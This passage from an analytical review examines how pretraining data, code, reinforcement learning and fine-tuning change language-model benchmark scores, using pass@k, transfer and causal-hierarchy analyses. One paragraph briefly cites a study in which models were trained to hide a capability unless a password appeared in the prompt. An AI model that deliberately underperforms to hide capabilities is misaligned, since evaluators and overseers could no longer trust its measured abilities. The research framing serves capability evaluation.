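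The other benchmarks are still hard to reconcile with one mediator, because C4 led to higher scores on HellaSwag and PIQA but lower scores on both ARC tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found differences in the same directions with slightly smaller Llama models and with Mamba models of both sizes. The gap on HellaSwag is small, but C4 is unlikely to have come out ahead on both HellaSwag and PIQA in all four comparisons by chance.

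Changes in data therefore cannot affect scores only through average loss. Average loss may still be a good mediator for changes in compute when the data stay the same. Separate losses for different types of text might also work better than the average. The FineWeb-Edu model had a lower loss on educational text than the C4 model (2.90 compared with 3.29), but the average did not show this difference. If these separate losses predicted all the benchmark scores, data could affect scores through a few shared abilities instead of many direct routes.

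### Does code teach models to reason?

Many developers add program code to pretraining text, partly in the hope of improving general reasoning. Earlier comparisons of models with and without code often did not control for the amount of training. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, give the example of Ma and colleagues, who found that code helped with logical, legal and scientific reasoning. Their model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, and the model without code on about 26.5 billion.

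Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) held the total amount of data constant when they studied the effects of code on reasoning and language tasks. Petty and colleagues did the same in one of their two experiments, where they trained models of about 374 million parameters on 132 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 90%. In the other experiment, they gave every model 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added varying amounts of code, up to half of the total. They trained models from five sets of random starting values for each mixture.

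More code in the pretraining data improved arithmetic and tasks that require structured output, such as translating a sentence like "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formal notation that identifies who did what. That task's test sentences put familiar words in new positions or familiar structures in new places, so the model has to recombine them. But more code could harm performance on tasks that depend on syntax, word forms or facts about the world. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, more code made the effects more uneven, raising scores on the tasks where models did best.

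A general reasoning ability does not explain this pattern well, because it should not make a model worse at syntax. A narrower ability to recombine familiar parts might explain it. Code could teach models this ability because programs reuse the same functions and variables in new combinations, and the ability would also help with the hedgehog sentences. If code does teach it, the benefit should extend to tasks with answers in ordinary English.

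Overlap in format could produce many of the same gains. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) makes this argument about tool calls, in which a language model writes a request for another program in a strict format. These requests are dominated by brackets, colons and quotation marks, which are common in code but rare in prose. Code also gives models practice at closing every bracket they open. Every symbol must be right, so small differences in familiarity with the format can change the score a lot, as in other tasks with many steps.

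Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their code includes comments and other passages in ordinary language, and that their web text probably includes some code. They did not remove the comments, and they suspect that seeing code next to a description of what it does may help with other tasks. A gain on word problems could therefore come from the code itself or from explanations written by programmers.

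An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking for answers to the same problems in two output formats and by training models with and without comments in the data. If the gains disappeared when models answered in plain English, the output format would be the likely cause. If they disappeared when the comments were removed, the likely cause would be the content of the data. Gains that survived both changes would be better evidence for a shared ability, though not necessarily a general one.

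Transfer between other kinds of text is ambiguous in the same way. Mizrahi and colleagues found that selecting web pages similar to a set of mathematics exercises raised the average score on their ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 60.4%, although none of the ten is mainly a mathematics test. Perhaps text about mathematics improves reasoning, but the method may also have favoured pages with questions and answers.

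### What each pattern of gains supports

The findings fall into three patterns: gains confined to the matching task, gains on a cluster of related tasks, and gains almost everywhere.

Pretraining on text resembling LAMBADA comes closest to producing a gain on the targeted benchmark alone. It raised the LAMBADA score by 4.3 points and lowered scores on eight of the other nine benchmarks. The ninth, WinoGrande, rose by 2.2 points, which could be chance. This pattern supports a task-specific route, at least within this set of benchmarks. However, LAMBADA might be the only benchmark in the set that depends heavily on following a long passage, and an improvement in that ability would produce the same pattern. Other tests of following long passages would distinguish between these explanations.

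Gains more often came in clusters. Text resembling any of ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ or MMLU raised the scores on all four. Text resembling either TriviaQA or WebQuestions, which both test factual knowledge, raised the scores on both. This pattern supports a narrower shared ability. We can use the proportionality condition to test for one without estimating loadings, by converting scores to log-odds and dividing the change on ARC-Challenge by the change on ARC-Easy for each selection of text. The ratio is between 0.86 and 1.15 for the seven selections that moved ARC-Easy most, including two that lowered both scores. The other three selections changed the scores too little to give a reliable ratio.

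The two ARC benchmarks therefore behave much as if they measured one ability. But they are the easy and hard parts of the same collection of science questions, so this is modest evidence of a general ability. The shared ability might just be knowledge of school science facts.

A general ability should raise scores on all kinds of tasks, and filtering sometimes came close to doing this. With Nemotron-CC, the DCLM-Baseline filter raised the average in all five categories of the 39 other benchmarks, by between 2.6 points in common sense and 7.8 in reading comprehension. Even targeting the ten original benchmarks raised all five averages, by between 1.2 and 5.7 points. Some of this may be a general improvement, since a filter can remove text that is useless for any task. But it could also come from many small skills that improved together, and the compute multipliers for the same filter ranged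 from 0.9 to 3.3. Most plausibly, good filtering improves something that many tasks share and also has large effects on particular groups of tasks.

### Noise, small models and displaced text

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest set of models for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 versions of the data, including some with the code removed, at 14 model sizes and with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. If all the effects of data passed through one ability, every benchmark would rank the 25 versions in the same order, apart from noise. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test without loadings would also impose (10 − 1) × (25 − 2) = 207 restrictions on the ten benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues instead studied whether results from small models can be used to choose the best data for larger ones. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly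 predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons between versions at 1 billion.

Their results also show how noise could hide direct effects. On most tasks, the standard deviation of scores between runs was up to 2 percentage points for some versions of the data. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs of each version, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an evaluator could easily miss a direct effect of 2 points. A benchmark that is noisier or insensitive at small scales might also appear unaffected by a change in data. The researchers could predict rankings on ARC-Easy with far less compute than on HellaSwag, and they could barely predict rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

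A continuous measure can reduce the noise but introduces another ambiguity. For most small models, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted the rankings at least as well as accuracy did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect exposure to the task's subject matter. If a change in data makes both right and wrong answers more likely, the model may have become more familiar with the topic without getting better at choosing the right answer.

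Most models in these studies are very small by current standards, and the effects of data may change with scale. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep rises from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³, so narrow selection probably suits small models better than large ones. When they trained their 7-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text, the average gain from targeting the ten benchmarks fell from 6.3 to 3.2 points. Part of that fall may only reflect the shape of the link function. For example, MMLU scores without filtering rose from near chance to 54.6%, which left less room for a sudden jump.

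With a fixed number of tokens, adding one kind of text means removing another, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. Training on text chosen to resemble HellaSwag lowered the TriviaQA score from 33.7% to 15.6%, probably because the filter discarded pages full of facts. That loss could have masked a rise in general ability. The table of gains compares two mixes of text, so it cannot isolate the effect of the text that was added.

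Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by adding code on top of the ordinary text, but this also increased the total amount of training. Their model with equal amounts of code and text trained on 264 billion tokens. It had more code than a model trained on 132 billion tokens of text, but also twice as much training. It had the same amount of training as a model trained on 264 billion tokens of text, but half as much text. Neither comparison changes only the code, though a gain that appears in both is unlikely to come only from extra training or from losing text that hurt performance.

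It is also unclear how many of these differences remain in the models people use. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test whether the gains from selecting pretraining data persist after post-training.

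## Does post-training change a different ability from pretraining compute?

Post-training can raise a model's benchmark scores substantially. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a developer of the open model OLMoE, reports that better post-training raised the model's average score from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged. More pretraining compute might have raised the average by as much, but perhaps through gains on different benchmarks.

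There are three main hypotheses about what post-training changes:

| Hypothesis | What post-training changes | Expected pattern of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | The general ability that pretraining compute raises | Gains on every benchmark, in the same proportions as gains from extra compute |
| Separate abilities | Narrower abilities, such as following instructions | Large gains on benchmarks that require those abilities, and little change elsewhere |
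| Elicitation | How reliably the model uses what it can already do | Large gains on the first attempt, but small gains over a base model that gets many attempts, good prompts or a little training |

A single post-training recipe can do all of these, since it usually has several steps. Interconnects favours elicitation and links it to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and afterwards learn only which format to answer in. It rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and the model's scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests.

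### Base models and their descendants

Zhang and colleagues compared base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard with their post-trained descendants. For each base model and benchmark, they calculated the lift by subtracting the base model's score from the best score among its descendants. The lifts were largest on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, and on the competition problems of MATH Level 5. They were much smaller on MMLU-Pro, graduate-level science (GPQA) and two sets of reasoning tasks (BBH and MuSR). This pattern held across the whole range of pretraining compute in the data.

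A rise in the ability that pretraining compute improves does not explain the gains from post-training well. If post-training worked only through that ability, it would be worth the same multiple of compute on every benchmark. But base models are already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro and far below them on MATH Level 5. The estimated attainable scores at 10²⁴ operations are similar, at 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, so a ceiling does not explain the difference. MATH Level 5 is also more sensitive to model size, but progress over time favoured mathematics by more than that difference would explain.

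The lifts do not describe any single recipe, since a different descendant may have the best score on each benchmark. They also depend on the number of descendants: Llama-3-8B has more than 600 in the data, while some base models have only about ten. The best of 600 scores will tend to be higher than the best of ten even if every recipe is equally good, and it may come from a model that someone tuned for the test. Both problems should inflate the lifts on every benchmark, so the small lifts, such as the one on MMLU-Pro, are more convincing than the large ones.

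Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training better than it predicts the model's score before. This fits the view that post-training elicits abilities the base model already has, since a base model might score badly only because it handles the test format poorly. But picking the best of many post-trained versions also removes bad luck, which could by itself make the trend smoother.

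The comparison doesn't show whether post-training created an ability to follow instructions or brought out one the base model already had. To find out, researchers have to test what the base model can do with more attempts.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The main dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to train models for mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code. Training then makes successful solutions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

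Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this teaches models to solve new problems. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then for one problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt (pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises the chance per attempt to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points and pass@256 by only 8. A large gain in pass@1 with almost none in pass@256 therefore suggests that the base model could already find the solution but rarely did.

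To estimate pass@k, Yue and colleagues sampled n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and calculated the chance that k of them chosen at random would include a correct one. If one of four answers is correct, a random pair includes it half the time, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

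In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems, on 821 similar ones that they had held out, and on MATH500, a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
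| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled on all three sets while pass@256 hardly moved. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms. On the held-out problems, pass@256 ended between 2.1 points below the base model and 0.6 points above it. On MATH500, all six algorithms finished slightly above the base model. These results are good evidence that training did not greatly widen the range of problems the model could solve. The evidence that training narrowed the range comes mostly from longer training, which lowered pass@256 on the held-out problems by 5.2 points. MATH500 is less informative because the base model already solved 96% of it in 256 attempts.

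After step 150, pass@1 rose another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on held-out problems and 1.9 on MATH500, so much of the later improvement was specific to problems the model was trained on.

Yue and colleagues' crossing curves are also hard to explain by a rise in one ability. If ability rises and nothing else changes, the chance of success rises on every problem, so pass@k can't fall at any k. Where the base model overtakes the trained one, training must have lowered the chance of success on some problems. For example, if training changes the chances on two problems from 30% and 3% to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises from 16.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. On Minerva, the trained model had more problems that it nearly always solved and more that it never solved. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at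 least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

A base model could get the right answer by luck given so many attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, so luck helped both models somewhat there.

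Part of the rise at k = 1 on MATH500, from 34.5% to 74.4%, may also reflect learning to answer properly rather than better reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompts, and these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits the trained model's reasoning capacity. But when they tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts (k). So post-training can extend what a model solves in many attempts, at least when a stronger model supplies the solutions.

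### Replies that depend on the base model

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is a direct reply to this conclusion, and Qu (2026) describes two more replies in *Primitives and Paths*. Yuan and colleagues taught models two separate operations but not how to combine them, and found that reinforcement learning could teach this. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved during pretraining, which improved success at both small and large k.

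Qu argues that these results need not conflict, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model already produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, training makes existing solutions more reliable. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so, in which case success should rise at large k too. If it lacks a necessary step, it needs other training first.

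Qu tested this on three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The tasks combined two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned the models on both operations, gave some of them up to 300 examples of combinations, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

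| Examples of combinations | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| 300 | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

The model with no examples performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. With 100 examples, the model succeeded often enough to learn, and pass@64 rose by 30 points. By Yue and colleagues' measure, reinforcement learning had extended what the model could solve. With 300 examples, pass@64 had little room to rise, and most of the gain was in pass@1.

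Training sometimes worked even when a model started with a test score of zero. Gemma-3-1B also solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, yet its average pass@1 afterwards was 48%. Qu found that it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems. The other property, knowing the separate steps, was a less useful predictor. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside combinations could use it there but scored almost zero on it alone, so a benchmark for that operation would not have detected their skill.

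The experiments used small models on an artificial task, and Qu accepts that they do not establish that testing the separate steps improves predictions. But they make it doubtful that reinforcement learning has a single effect size that an evaluator could apply across base models. If more pretraining makes rare solutions reachable in post-training, the effects of pretraining compute and post-training will not simply add together, even on a log-odds scale.

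### Does training on mathematics help with other tasks?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. They fine-tuned one copy on solutions written by a larger model and trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested both on 12 benchmarks. These are nine of the results, in percentages:

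| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
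| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods had similar effects on mathematics and science scores but opposite effects on programming, instruction following and common sense. If both methods affected scores only through the same single ability, one method's gains would be a constant multiple of the other's, so at least one must have affected scores in some other way.

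Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores, but the gains were too uneven to clearly show a general improvement. AIME24, a mathematics benchmark, rose by 43 points, while IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by less than one. Whatever helped the model with mathematics therefore did little for instruction following. The gains on science and programming are better evidence of a reasoning ability that extends beyond mathematics.

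The planning result looks more like elicitation. The base model scored 10.7%, while all three versions trained on mathematics scored between 65% and 69%, even though the third, which Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on shorter solutions, improved much less at mathematics. Three different recipes are unlikely to have taught the same amount of planning. More probably, the base model could already answer many of these questions but did not do so in the form the test required. Similarly, the fine-tuned model's 2.3% on HaluEval could mean that it no longer gave usable answers rather than that it had lost the ability to recognise false claims.

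ACPBench dominates Huan and colleagues' main measure, the transferability index. They divide each gain by the base model's score, average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks, and divide the average outside mathematics by the average for mathematics. For reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of about 80%, but without ACPBench it would be about 15%. The version fine-tuned on shorter solutions has an index of 742%, mainly because its relative gain in mathematics was small. The separate scores are a much better guide to transfer than the index.

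Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 existing models and found better transfer after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence. In that experiment, reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and next-token probabilities less than fine-tuning did. Smaller changes would be expected if reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more likely, but a small internal change could still produce a new skill.

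### What further training takes away

A post-training recipe can also lower scores on tasks it does not target. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues measured such losses in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. They trained each model on general data mixed with either legal or medical data. The models had already been post-trained, so the study measures the effect of further post-training, not the effect of the whole step from base model to finished product.

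Thede and colleagues distinguish what a model can do when prompted well, what it tends to do by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They combined 28 benchmarks to test these separately. A single average would have hidden large differences between them. In relative terms, training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data changed its MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores by less than 1% but lowered its multilingual score by 16.4%.

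Under matched training conditions, the average loss was 12.7% after instruction fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and 2.7% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two answers. The losses also differed between model families. Llama lost up to 29% in multilingual performance after fine-tuning on legal data, while Gemma lost almost none. However, the rate at which Gemma attempted tasks with incomplete instructions fell by 55%.

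The losses differ too much for post-training to be only raising or lowering a single ability. Some may reflect changes in behaviour more than in competence. The Llama models lost 13.5% on instruction following after fine-tuning, but the loss shrank to 1.7% after preference optimisation. The ability may have survived fine-tuning, although preference optimisation used 126,000 examples and could have taught it again. Thede and colleagues also count shorter answers as a form of forgetting, but these are not clearly a loss, since some users would prefer them.

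### How little training is enough

If post-training brings out an existing ability, it should need less new information than teaching the ability from scratch. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a small random selection of a model's parameters and leaving the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of a model with billions.

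At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two short sentences of text. That is far too little to store much new knowledge, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its other parameters. But 200 bytes could be enough to get the model to use an answer format, which may account for half of the gap on some tests.

*Bits That Count* estimates how much generalisable information a model learns during fine-tuning. Bringing out an existing capability required orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge of the task.

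Both approaches address whether a skill is new, not whether it is general. A few bits of information could teach a model to write out its reasoning, which would help with many tasks, or to put its answer in a box, as one benchmark requires. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would still have to check which other scores rose.

The counterargument is that post-training can also teach on a large scale. Interconnects cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset where performance kept improving as the number of training examples rose to 14.3 million. But according to the article, most of the gain came early, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now achieve more. Interconnects also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new, because the pretraining data may have included it.

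### When ability stays fixed and the score moves

A developer can raise a model's score without further training by asking it to reason step by step, including worked examples in the prompt, or sampling many answers and choosing the most common. These methods don't change the model's parameters. If ability is a property of the trained model, they don't change its ability either, and the whole gain comes from a change in how ability turns into a score.

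Ruan and colleagues found that a base model's capabilities can predict how much chain-of-thought prompting improves its GSM8K score, even though prompting doesn't change the model. Predictable gains are therefore not evidence that a method changed the underlying ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, so the models' scores could change while their ability stayed the same. They found that fine-tuning was the best way to reveal the capability without the password.

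Post-training can do the same thing permanently. A simple way to describe it is:

score = share of answers in a usable form × chance that a usable answer is correct

Suppose a base model gives usable answers 40% of the time and 60% of those are correct, so it scores 24%. The usable share is the ceiling on its score. Post-training raises that ceiling to 95% without changing the model's reasoning, so the score rises to 57%. An evaluator who assumed a ceiling of 100% and a discrimination of 1 would calculate that ability had risen by 1.43 units. On a harder benchmark, where only 20% of usable answers are correct, the score would rise from 8% to 19%, and the same calculation would give a rise of 0.99. The evaluator might then look for a task-specific explanation of the difference, even though post-training raised the ceiling by the same amount on both benchmarks and left ability unchanged.

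A shift along the ability scale would be even harder to notice. If post-training made every question one unit easier for the model, the log-odds on each benchmark would rise by that benchmark's discrimination, just as they would if ability rose by one unit. The gains would be proportional to the loadings and pass VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, even if the evaluator regarded the underlying ability as fixed.

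Which description is right depends partly on what "ability" means. If it means what a model does on a normal first attempt, elicitation raises ability, and the gain in scores is an indirect effect. If it means the best the model can do under favourable conditions, the same gain is a direct effect, which may change scores on every benchmark and leave none to serve as an anchor. Users usually care about the normal attempt. Someone assessing whether a model could be dangerous may care more about its best performance, because someone else might find a way to elicit it.

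To measure ability in the second sense, an evaluator can give the base model and the post-trained model the same favourable conditions, such as worked examples, many attempts, or equal training on the task before testing. If the gap between them disappears, the simplest explanation is that post-training elicited an ability the base model already had. If the gap remains, the post-trained model may have learned something new, or the base model may have needed better prompts.

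### Do the results hold for larger models?

These experiments are small compared with the reinforcement learning behind the leading models of 2026. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment used one with 14 billion, and Qu's models had at most 1.7 billion. Thede and colleagues included models of up to 80 billion parameters but tested reinforcement learning only on medium-sized ones. On average, those models lost about as much ability from reinforcement learning as from preference optimisation, although some lost more of their ability to follow formats and instructions.

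The limit that Yue and colleagues found is the result most likely to change with scale. When they sampled 32 solutions per problem during training instead of 8, success at large k improved slightly, though the base model still did better. They left open whether much more training would reverse this. They also suggest that current methods explore too little and don't let models revise their work in response to feedback. Qu's results also suggest that the limit could change with scale, since a training run that samples more solutions is more likely to find the rare successes it needs.

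Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from open models released up to March 2026, which they evaluated themselves. On MATH Level 5, the best attainable scores rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. Newer post-training may therefore work better on stronger base models, as Qu would expect. But the models' training also changed in other ways, and an S-shaped link could produce the same pattern if weaker models were still near the floor.

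Testing the leading commercial models directly would require access to each model before and after reinforcement learning. Without the earlier version, an outside evaluator can measure how often the finished model succeeds in 256 attempts, but not how many of the test problems the model could already solve before that training.

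## Can leaderboard data reveal which abilities cause others?

The causal diagram so far has arrows from training to abilities and from abilities to scores, but none between abilities. Arrows between abilities would add another route from training to scores. If better instruction following makes a model better at mathematics, training on instructions could raise its mathematics score without improving general ability or any practice at mathematics. Jin and colleagues look for these arrows in public leaderboard scores, then test one by fine-tuning models.

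### Two hypotheses and a common cause

Jin and colleagues first assume that a few latent abilities govern benchmark scores, and that the map from abilities to scores is the same for every base model in the analysis. They also assume that the abilities form a hierarchy, in which each ability depends only on those before it and on a shock of its own. The order is the same for every base model, but the weights can differ. With three abilities:

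first ability = shock 1

second ability = a × first ability + shock 2

third ability = b × first ability + c × second ability + shock 3

A shock is anything that changes one ability without first changing another. Among models that share a base model, shocks come mostly from differences in fine-tuning. If a fine-tuning recipe raises the first ability by 1, the third rises by b + a × c.

The hypotheses rule out direct effects, so the analysis has to treat a gain on only one test as either a change in one of the abilities or error.

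The base model is a common cause of all the abilities. Models built from a strong base model tend to do better on every benchmark than models built from a weak one. Instruction-following and mathematics scores would therefore rise together across a whole leaderboard even if neither ability affected the other. The base model also influences how much fine-tuning helps. To account for both effects, Jin and colleagues analyse the models built from each base model separately.

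Comparing models that share a base model also holds model size and pretraining compute fixed. This avoids the problem Kearns found in other factor analyses, where the main factor was often a stand-in for scale. The leaderboard does not reliably record each model's base model, so the researchers inferred it from names, architectures and parameter counts. They could do so for 3,360 of the 4,576 models.

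### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Their method, Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA), begins with independent component analysis, which looks for components such that knowing one gives no information about the others. Principal components are only required to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Independence can identify the shocks only if they are not normally distributed, because many different mixtures of independent normal variables are also independent.

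Jin and colleagues run this analysis separately on the descendants of each base model. Each analysis gives three components, which are weighted sums of the six benchmark scores. If the hierarchy is right, these components are the three shocks.

They then search for one map from benchmarks to abilities that fits every base model. A simplified example has two abilities, reasoning and instruction following. Suppose reasoning affects instruction following with a weight of 0.5 in base model X and 2 in base model Y. The independent components are then:

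| Base model | One component | The other component |
|---|---|---|
| X | reasoning | instruction following − 0.5 × reasoning |
| Y | reasoning | instruction following − 2 × reasoning |

Reasoning appears by itself in both rows, so it comes first in the hierarchy. The other components differ only in how much reasoning they contain. After the analyst removes the part of X and Y that lies in the direction of reasoning, both point in the same direction, which represents the second ability.

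If the weight had been 0.5 in both base models, both components would have matched, and the analyst could not have told which ability came first. The analyst can therefore infer causal order only from differences between base models.

Independent component analysis gives the components in no particular order, so the researchers must align them across base models. Three components have six possible orders, so four base models have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. For each combination, they estimate the shared map and refine the weights for each base model. They keep the combination with the lowest inexactness, which measures how far the fitted shocks are from being independent. Inexactness is roughly the share of each fitted shock that comes from the other independent components, averaged over the shocks, in the base model where this average is largest. An exact hierarchy has an inexactness of zero.

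Jin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the hierarchy if the data are exact, there are at least as many base models as abilities, the shocks are not normally distributed, and the weights vary enough between base models. Even then, the method cannot distinguish an ability from a mixture of that ability and those before it in the hierarchy. For example, "instruction following" and "instruction following plus twice general ability" would fit the scores equally well.

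### Three abilities in a row

The researchers started with the five base models whose principal components nearly coincided. They got the lowest inexactness, 0.04, by dropping Qwen2-7B and keeping the two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models.

To choose among the possible mixtures, they adjusted each ability to match one benchmark as closely as possible. The first ability matched BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with an R² of 0.94. The second matched IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, with an R² of 0.90, and the third matched MATH Level 5 almost perfectly. They interpret the abilities as general problem solving, instruction following and advanced mathematical reasoning, in that causal order. These are the estimated weights:

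| Base model | General ability → instruction following | General ability → mathematics | Instruction following → mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

A 10-point rise in instruction following would therefore raise mathematics by 2.7 points in Llama-3-8B and by 5.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

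Other results support the view that the first ability comes mainly from pretraining. Among officially released models, an S-shaped function of pretraining compute, with an adjustment for fine-tuning, explained 57% of the variance in BBH scores but only 36% of the variance in IFEval scores. At equal compute, fine-tuned models scored 12.8 points higher than pretrained ones on IFEval and 1.7 points lower on BBH. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on BBH itself, scores on the same test sets barely improved.

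The hierarchy fits less exactly than an inexactness of 0.04 implies, because this measure leaves out some of the misfit. On a broader measure of how well the hierarchy reproduces the independent components, the relative error was between 16% and 23%. The researchers also searched through more than a thousand combinations, and they do not report how low the inexactness would be if the same search were run on unrelated scores.

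### Fine-tuning on instructions

Leaderboard data can only suggest that one ability causes another, so the researchers also fine-tuned models to follow instructions, using prompts from IFEval and answers written by GPT-4. The table gives percentage scores before and after fine-tuning. It includes Gemma-2-9B, which is not one of the four base models in the causal graph.

| Model | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
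|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 | 53 → 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 | 41 → 40 |

BBH and MMLU-Pro hardly moved, so general ability cannot explain most of the gains on IFEval, and the training must have acted mainly through a narrower route. If Jin and colleagues' diagram contained only general ability, Qwen2.5-7B's five-point gain in mathematics would also count as a direct effect. Because their diagram includes instruction following, the gain is instead an indirect effect that passes through it.

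The graph correctly predicts larger gains in mathematics for the two Qwen models than for Llama, but it overestimates all three gains. One can use the published weights to calculate how far each model's instruction-following ability rose, then multiply by the weight of the arrow to mathematics. This predicts gains on MATH Level 5 of about 9 points for Llama-3-8B, 11 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12 for Qwen2.5-14B. The actual gains in the experiment were 0, 5 and 3.

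The predictions may be too high because the models trained on IFEval's own prompts. Some of the improvement on IFEval could come from memorised answers, in which case instruction following improved less than the score did. The experiment would then be a poor test of the causal link, because we wouldn't know how much instruction following had improved.

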